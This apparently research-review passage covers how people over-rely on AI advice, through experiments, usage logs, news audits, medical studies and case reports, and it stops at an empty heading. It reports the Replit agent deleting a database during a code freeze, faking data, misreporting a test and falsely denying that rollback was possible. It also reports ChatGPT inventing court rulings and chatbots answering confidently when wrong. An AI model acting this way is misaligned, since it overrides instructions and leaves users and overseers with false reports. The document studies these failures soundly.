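Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied whether the AI's advice was right. Their 1,372 participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

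In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the AI consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They then followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender".

The 79.8% figure is too high as a measure of the AI's influence, because people often reach the tempting answer without help. Comparing accuracy with and without AI is a better test. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by about 14 when the advice was wrong.

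Since the AI was right about half the time, people with access solved about 51% overall, which was 5 points more than people without it. Even an AI that was wrong on every second puzzle therefore helped a little on average. If people behaved the same way however often the AI was right, their accuracy would be

31.5 + (share of puzzles the AI gets right) × (71.0 − 31.5)

This equals the unaided 45.8% when the AI is right on about 36% of puzzles, so an AI would do harm on average only if it were right less often than that. The break-even point is low because people find these puzzles hard. For a task that people do well alone, the AI would have to be right much more often to break even.

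Access to AI raised confidence more than it raised accuracy. Average confidence was 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it, and overconfidence grew from about 20 percentage points to about 26. People who happened to receive more wrong advice were not significantly less confident than the rest.

In a second experiment with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Among those who consulted the AI at least twice, accuracy under time pressure was 71.3% when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the time limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. People who worked alone without a time limit solved 46.9%, far fewer than those who used a correct AI under time pressure.

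In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice it received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. It also followed 92.2% of the right advice, compared with 87.6%. The participants were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious of all advice. Payment and feedback always came together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

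Once people made this extra effort, the half-right AI no longer helped. The group with payment and feedback solved 63.3% of puzzles with AI available and 64.2% without it. They also still accepted most of the wrong advice, even though they had money at stake and could see that the AI was sometimes mistaken.

Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust in AI would make them better at spotting its errors.

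### What users learn from an explanation

To reject a wrong answer, a user needs some sign that it is wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested whether models' explanations provide one. The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models, dating from 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively.

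The 301 participants read a question and the model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers also measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants could not see. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates did so with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than chance (0.5). The probabilities therefore contained information about accuracy that participants did not get from the explanations.

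Participants also generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A person who expected a model's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

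People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did not judge answers about it significantly better. But most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how well experts would have done.

A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of about nine words. But the extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements). People seem to have treated length as a sign of quality.

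Wording had a strong effect too. Participants gave much lower estimates when an answer began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues selected the existing responses in which the two happened to agree. They could do this because the wording had varied independently of the model's confidence. For these responses, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

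Their own answers did not improve, though. On multiple-choice questions, participants also had to pick an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they picked the model's. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can find a better one, ask someone else or leave the question open. This experiment allowed none of these, so it may understate how much accurate warnings help in ordinary life.

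### Consultants inside and outside the AI's competence

Those participants knew little about the subjects of the questions. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group on the kind of work they normally do. These were about 7% of the firm's consultants who did not manage others. According to the HBS AI Institute's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the study first appeared as a working paper in September 2023. It used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, so its findings about what AI can do are out of date.

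Roughly half of the consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch, a project that GPT-4 could do well. Human graders gave their work an average of 4.4 out of 10 when they had no AI, 5.7 when they had GPT-4, and 5.9 when they also received an overview of how to write prompts. The consultants with AI also finished more of the project's 18 parts (91% to 93%, compared with 82%) in less time.

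Consultants who had done worse on a preliminary task improved the most. Regression to the mean could explain some of this, because people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, with or without AI.

The other consultants had to solve a business problem using figures and interviews. The researchers had tested the problem beforehand to make sure GPT-4 needed human guidance to get it right.

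| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Rated coherence | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with AI were wrong more often, but they worked faster and produced more coherent text. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the groups that made more mistakes. This is a problem for organisations that rely on a reviewer to catch errors, because the reviewer may see only the finished document.

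The overview did not protect the consultants who received it, and may have made them do worse. The 11-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, as each had only about 120 people. Knowing how to get better output from GPT-4 is a different skill from knowing when to distrust it.

As with the film questions, the researchers chose the business problem because the AI struggled with it, so the result doesn't show how often consultants meet such problems. A model from late 2026 might well solve this one. More importantly, skilled people working in their own field, with bonuses and promotion partly at stake, did not reliably notice that GPT-4 was doing the task badly. No consultant did both this kind of task and the kind GPT-4 did well, so none could compare them.

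### Good answers that users don't get

People can also lose out when they don't use correct AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which the AI was right, mainly because they often didn't consult it. They would have solved all of those puzzles if they had always consulted the AI and copied its answer.

A medical experiment found a much larger loss. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and decide what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home.

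When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than people who used other sources.

Overreliance can't explain most of this gap, because participants would have done far better if they had pasted the whole description into the chatbot and copied its answer. The loss must have occurred in the conversation, either because people left out details the model needed or didn't act on the relevant part of its reply.

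A model that was better at assessing itself could recognise when it lacked the details to advise someone, and ask for them before answering. A test that supplies all the relevant facts at the start can't measure this ability, so the models' high scores when tested alone were a poor guide to how much they would help the public.

### Does a better AI make people less careful?

The theory of automation predicts that people check a system less as it becomes more reliable. Unlike the experiments described so far, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this directly. It compared people who used a more reliable AI with people who used a less reliable one on the same task, in a preregistered experiment with 181 professional recruiters.

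In one experiment, each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés, and a random subset of them received recommendations from an algorithm. The recruiters had to judge the applicants' ability in mathematics, according to a passage by the business scholar Ethan Mollick quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024). The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so the researcher could compare these judgements with real scores.

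Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. They did worse than recruiters with the lower-quality AI, who stayed more alert and critical. Mollick adds that they also made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI.

The drop in effort alone would not be a bad sign, since checking a more reliable system prevents less harm. The worse decisions matter more, because they mean that the lost effort outweighed the gain from better recommendations. In Dell'Acqua's formal model, this outcome is possible but not inevitable. The evidence comes from a single experiment on one kind of judgement, which used recommendations about candidates rather than a chatbot that explains its answers.

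There is more evidence on older kinds of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. It found that more automation improved performance when the automation worked, but made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when it failed. These problems were most likely once a system moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

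This meta-analysis compared systems by how much of the job they did, not by how often they were right. It is often relevant to claims about reliability, but it supports the part of the theory about the extent of automation. It also suggests that a chatbot that recommends a decision is riskier than one that only organises the evidence, though all 18 experiments predate such chatbots.

### AI advice compared with human advice

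A review cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people often give too little weight to advice from other people. They typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when averaging the two views would be more accurate. Marcoccia and colleagues' own participants deferred far more.

The comparison is unfair, however, because a person can't move a third of the way towards someone else's estimate without having one of their own, and many of the participants had no idea what vehicle a character in an Italian comedy drives. None of the experiments included a group that received the same wrong answers from a human adviser, either. People might accept any ready answer to a question they can't answer themselves, and a confident stranger might have misled them as often as Step 3.5 Flash did.

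Earlier research on whether people trust algorithms is mixed. Shaw and Nave cite one study in which people stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and another in which they preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. People may start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they notice errors, which would explain both findings. In most of the experiments described here, nobody told participants that the AI had been wrong.

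In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group got feedback that showed them the AI's errors. This group rejected wrong advice twice as often as the group without feedback. It also followed right advice slightly more often, so it had not turned against the AI in general. The improvement depended on learning the right answer within seconds, which someone who asks a chatbot for legal or medical advice rarely does.

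### Which findings will last

These experiments used models from 2022 to 2026, so their findings about what AI can and can't do are already becoming outdated, but their findings about people are likely to last longer. Participants accepted fluent wrong answers from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Step 3.5 Flash, on tasks as different as consulting problems and film trivia. In all three experiments that compared people's confidence with and without AI, they were more confident with it. Longer explanations probably still impress readers, whichever model writes them.

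Even these findings could change as people gain experience. Nearly all the participants used the AI for a single short session, often for a few cents, and the AI was built into the survey, which may have encouraged them to use it. Newer models could also behave differently. A model that often declined to answer, as Gemini 4 Argon does on hard factual questions, would have given the film participants much less to copy. These experiments don't show whether people would then have declined too or made up an answer.

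The most common case, an AI that is wrong only occasionally, is also the least studied. In the experiments with films, puzzles and explanations, the AI was wrong on more than a third of the questions, and sometimes on nearly all of them. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether advice that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. If it did, most of the reduction would be sensible, and the harm would be limited to the few wrong answers.

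Rare errors are hard to study in controlled experiments because few participants would encounter one. If an AI were wrong 2% of the time, only about 11% of people who asked it six questions would see at least one mistake. Researchers would need far more questions per person, or records of people using AI in their normal work.

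## Field trials, usage data and surveys

Everyday use is harder to study than a laboratory task, but it gives a better idea of how much people rely on AI. The evidence comes from trials on developers' own projects, logs of AI products, audits of chatbots' answers, records of doctors' performance and surveys of users.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. The developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

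The developers forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, having predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Using the tools throughout the study therefore hardly changed the developers' opinion of them. One difficulty is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so each developer had to guess how long the other way would have taken.

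The slowdown itself is now history. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In its update, METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
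| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more developers. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time, and METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

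The developers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help, though they were poor at judging how much. The reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The second trial makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to current tools, but METR's update has no new comparison of how fast developers thought they were with how long they took. METR again warns that developers' reports of large speed-ups can be unreliable. Both trials also measure how people misjudge a tool rather than how the tool misjudges itself. The two problems are connected because people who overrate a tool have less reason to check its work.

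### How users supervise a coding agent

Product logs cover far more people than a trial can. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with the API that other companies use to access its models.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

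Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by watching it and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it and so has less need to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would need more human input.

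The most experienced users are also unusual. The approval figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who found the agent untrustworthy had probably stopped using it long before reaching that many.

The theory of automation predicts that automatic approval will increase when a system works acceptably for a long time. The logs can't show whether the increase is excessive. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and in the coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, models often rated failed patches as likely successes.

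Manual approval of an AI agent's request doesn't prove that anyone has checked it. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that people approve 93% of agents' permission requests. That rate would be sensible if about 93% of the requests were harmless, but people who clicked "yes" without reading would produce a similar rate.

People were also less involved in harder work. On the interface used by other companies, they had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they did not.

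### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Claude's reasons for stopping weaken this as evidence of self-assessment. Claude stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for a password or other access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%. These five reasons account for 92% of the stops, and none of them is doubt about whether Claude could do the job. An agent can be good at noticing missing information and still overrate its ability to use it.

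Anthropic's study also doesn't measure how often Claude reported finishing work that it hadn't finished. An agent that mistakenly reports a fault as fixed ends its turn the same way as one that has fixed it, so counting stops and interruptions can't distinguish the two cases.

### Auditing chatbots on the news

Audits check whether answers are right. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a large audit with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They then rated 2,709 answers.

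They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page didn't support. Significant inaccuracies, including altered quotations, affected 20%. Gemini had the worst overall result, with problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The four assistants had similar rates of significant inaccuracy, from 18% to 22%. In one answer, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

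The assistants declined only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full set, which included the broadcasters' own additional questions. That is 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first audit in December 2024. About one answer in five was significantly inaccurate, so the assistants evidently answered many questions that they should have declined or answered with a warning. The later audit did not count warnings within answers, but several broadcasters complained that the assistants sounded confident and seldom said that something was unknown.

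The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) links the fall in chatbots' refusals to web search. It cites an analysis by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that their non-response rate fell from 31% to 0% in the year to August 2025 while false information became more common. Search gives a chatbot something to answer with, even if the page it finds is wrong or out of date.

The 45% figure needs some caution. The broadcasters had a commercial and reputational interest in what they were judging, which was how AI companies used the broadcasters' journalism. They also told the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, an instruction that few ordinary users would give and that may have caused some of the sourcing errors.

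In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two audits. The first audit used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, so the comparison is not exact.

A Polish repeat of the international audit produced very similar results. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that 46% of answers had a significant error and 19% had serious inaccuracies. The researchers put only 60 questions to each of three assistants, so the results for any one assistant are rough. Errors were more common on specialist subjects such as health, building and gardening (60%) than on those from the national newspapers (33%). If that pattern holds more widely, people who test a chatbot on headlines will expect too much of its practical advice.

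### Newer audits with better scores

Chatbots have scored higher in more recent tests, partly because the tasks were easier. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots in February 2026 on 2,100 questions based on BBC reports from the same day. Four of the six chose the right answer from five options more than 90% of the time. When the researchers removed the options in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 16% to 17% on average.

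The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a subtle falsehood, like one a user might introduce by misremembering a story. Models that scored 88% to 96% on questions without false details scored only 19% to 70% on questions with them. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A high score on accurate questions is therefore a poor guide to whether a chatbot will notice a user's mistake.

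*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) also presents its results as better than earlier audits suggested. The original article fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in summaries by three AI browsers. But the EBU's journalists rated whole answers rather than individual sentences. If each sentence independently had an 82.8% chance of being supported, a five-sentence summary would be fully supported only 0.828⁵ = 39% of the time. Errors probably cluster in some summaries, which would raise that figure, and an unsupported sentence may still be true. Even so, the paper's result is compatible with the EBU's.

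From mid-July 2026, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks to see whether their answers stayed the same, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The answers were usually right. But when asked for the year England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave 2025, the year of the women's team's latest European title, on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

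Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the main problem was tone, because correct and outdated answers came with the same confidence. Someone who asks only once also can't tell that the chatbot gave a different answer the day before.

Companies sometimes object that auditors test the wrong product. Google, for example, complained that a separate analysis by Full Fact used outdated Gemini models through a channel for developers. The EBU avoided this problem by testing the consumer versions. But audits of this kind don't involve readers, so they can't show how many people would have believed the errors.

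### Doctors before and after AI

AI may also affect how well people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The clinics then switched it on or off according to the date.

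The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

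Patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier and later groups, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The later group had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people tend to have fewer. After adjustment for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later group. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that seasonal variation, longer-term trends or other changes in the mix of patients could explain the result. The study also covers only one country and three months in each period.

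Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the system on other days and may have got used to waiting for its marks. The study also doesn't show that AI reduces detection overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which detection was 8.1 points higher with AI. The danger would arise on days when the system is off or fails.

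A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
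|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After losing it, neither group did significantly better or worse than before they had it. For the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish ones, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise, so a moderate decline is still possible.

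The two studies could also both be right. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mostly have missed smaller growths. Such a change might not show up in the Norwegian measure, which leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres. The Norwegian doctors also lost access to the AI completely, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Together, the two studies make lasting harm to skill look less likely than the Polish study alone did, but they don't rule it out.

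### Low trust and heavy use

Surveys often find that people distrust AI even as they use it more. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a survey of news habits in many countries, found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10%. Only 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

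Separating users from non-users removes part of this conflict. Among people who used chatbots for news, 44% trusted that news, compared with 17% of everyone else. Only about one person in ten was a user, so the average of 20% mostly describes people who don't use chatbots for news.

The same survey found that 4% of respondents always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original source. The share among chatbot users must be higher, because the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 countries, including those who never use chatbots. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even at that rate, most users read only the chatbot's version.

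Answers also depend on what the survey asks about. In BBC research cited by the EBU, just over a third of UK adults completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, as did almost half of those under 35. But Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* reports that in Ofcom's 2026 survey of 5,397 UK adults, people who got news from AI and other new digital platforms rated that news much less trustworthy than users of broadcast, print and radio rated theirs. Someone might trust a chatbot to summarise a long email but not to report on a war.

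Many software developers use AI even though they distrust it. Dubach reports that in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers did not trust AI's output, and 66% named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their main frustration. Favourable views had fallen from 70% to 60%. Dubach also reports that three other surveys found that 90% to 93% of developers use AI. METR had trouble finding developers who would do even half their work without it.

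This combination can be sensible, because a developer who expects one suggestion in three to be wrong can still save time if running the code quickly exposes the bad ones. People who use a tool every month may also check its work before accepting it, and these surveys of use don't measure whether they do.

People who distrust AI may still not check its answers carefully. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, even people with money at stake accepted most of the wrong advice. A person may doubt AI in general but believe a particular answer because nothing about it looks wrong.

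### What people can report about their own reliance

Surveys are a good way to find out what people think of AI and which tools they choose. In a 2025 survey of 4,189 people by the consumer organisation Which?, 37% of ChatGPT's users said it was the only AI tool they used to search for information. Those people don't compare its answers with another chatbot's, though they may check them in other ways.

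Surveys are much worse at measuring errors, because people can report only the ones they noticed. YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* found that one in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding every day had "never" known it to hallucinate. Some of them may ask only easy questions, while others may have received many false answers and never checked one. The survey can't distinguish between these groups. A campaign that taught people to check answers could therefore make AI look less reliable, because they would report more errors.

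People also misjudge effects they experience directly, as the developers in METR's first trial did. METR still hopes that carefully chosen questions, combined with records of how people spend their time, can give useful information about productivity. Researchers could similarly compare what people say about checking an AI's work with records of how often they opened a source or tested the output.

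### Missing records of doubt and checking

Field data rarely show, for the same task, whether the AI was right, whether it signalled doubt and whether the user checked its work. Without all three, it is hard to tell why an error wasn't caught.

Suppose a company finds that 40 of the 1,000 invoices an AI prepared last month went out with mistakes. How the company should respond to this 4% error rate depends on how many of the 40 the AI had flagged. If it had flagged 35, the staff ignored good warnings, and the company should change how it presents or handles them. If it had flagged only two, the staff had little warning, and the company needs either a system that is better at detecting its own errors or more checks on unflagged invoices.

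Developers could collect some of this information. Anthropic can already follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, including the agent's questions and the user's interruptions, although its privacy rules prevent researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. But users make many checks outside the product. If a lawyer reads a chatbot's answer and then looks up the case in a law library, that check doesn't appear in the chatbot's logs.

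## Case reports: when users relied on a system past its limits

A well-documented incident can supply what usage data usually lack: what the system told its user, what the user did next and which check would have caught the mistake. The incidents here come from software development, the courts, mountaineering and driving. They involve three kinds of failure, and each needs a different check:

- A system can make a false statement about the world, for example by citing a court ruling that does not exist. The user can catch this by looking in an independent source.
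- A system can make a false statement about its own powers or actions, for example by reporting that it cannot reverse a deletion. People may believe this more readily, because a system seems well placed to know what it can do. The product's documentation or activity log is a better guide.
- A system can act where it should have stopped. Reading its output carefully may then come too late, so protection has to come from limits on what the system is able to do.

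### Replit's deleted database

Replit runs a service for "vibe coding", which means building software from descriptions in ordinary language. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Replit billed itself as "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted software that an operations manager with no coding skills had made with Replit. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, tried the service in July 2025 and had a prototype within hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

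The next day, Lemkin complained that Replit's AI agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and misreporting the result of a test. He then found that it had deleted the project's database during a code freeze, when it had been told to change nothing. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The incident involved all three failures: fake data, a false statement about recovery, and an unauthorized deletion.

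Only an instruction in a chat protected the live data. Replit used the same database for testing and for the live app, and SaaStr says it had not realised this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate the test and live databases. Replit now tells customers in its documentation that changes to the development database don't directly modify live data.

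Separating the databases would not have corrected the agent's false statement about recovery, which needed a different check. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he had since learned about AI, he would have challenged the statement. He could also have checked Replit's quick-start guide, which, as The Stack points out, already included the information that a rollback reversed database changes.

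SaaStr says that the agent "lied", but also that it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. An honest misjudgement is therefore enough to explain the false statement. The agent should have told Lemkin that it didn't know, but it answered anyway.

The agent's explanation that it "panicked" when database queries came back empty is weak evidence of why it acted. It wrote this afterwards, in reply to an angry customer, and experiments on introspection give little reason to trust a model's explanations of its own actions.

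Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from a production database, but much of the rest of the account comes from Lemkin and his company. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" overstates the status of a project he had built so quickly. Accounts also differ on some details, such as the context of the eleven warnings in capital letters that Lemkin said he gave the agent. SaaStr connects them with the code freeze, while The Register quotes his remark just after describing another error, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

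### Invented rulings in court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and received several rulings that did not exist. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT said it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases. He had asked ChatGPT to check its own output, when a search of those databases would have found nothing.

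Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers over the filing in 2023. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The term "existing law" refers to a US federal court rule under which a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. An invented ruling can support neither. Castel did not object to lawyers using AI, but he held them responsible for checking what it produced, and he criticised these two for standing by the invented rulings after others had questioned them.

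AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York, who warned that invented rulings waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. They may also damage the reputations of the judges whose names appear on them.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps the best-known count of such cases, a worldwide database he began in April 2025. It had 206 cases by that July. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though he may still find more cases from the weeks already counted.

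Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Warnings from courts may also have made people more careful, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed. The count also reflects earlier behaviour, because a court usually rules some time after it receives a filing.

A separate Canadian count is still rising. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that the website Courtready.ca found 8 Canadian decisions mentioning improper use of AI in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026. People representing themselves were involved in 83% of the decisions examined. Good writing has become a less useful sign of careful research in their filings. The chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court has observed that they now submit better-written documents with more fictitious references, which the courts have to verify one by one.

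The missing check is simple when the cited ruling doesn't exist, because a search won't find it. It takes longer to discover that a real ruling doesn't support the argument. Reading the ruling is more reliable than asking a second AI tool, even a specialist one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found legal research systems with built-in search hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

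The size of the problem is disputed, and Charlotin's own view seems to have changed. In July 2025 he told NPR (2025) that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found. By November 2026 he had found more than ten times as many, but told Robert that he didn't think there were that many, all things considered. Both statements can be true, since 2,334 embarrassing filings is a large number but may be a tiny share of all filings prepared with AI.

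### Three hikers on Mount Shasta

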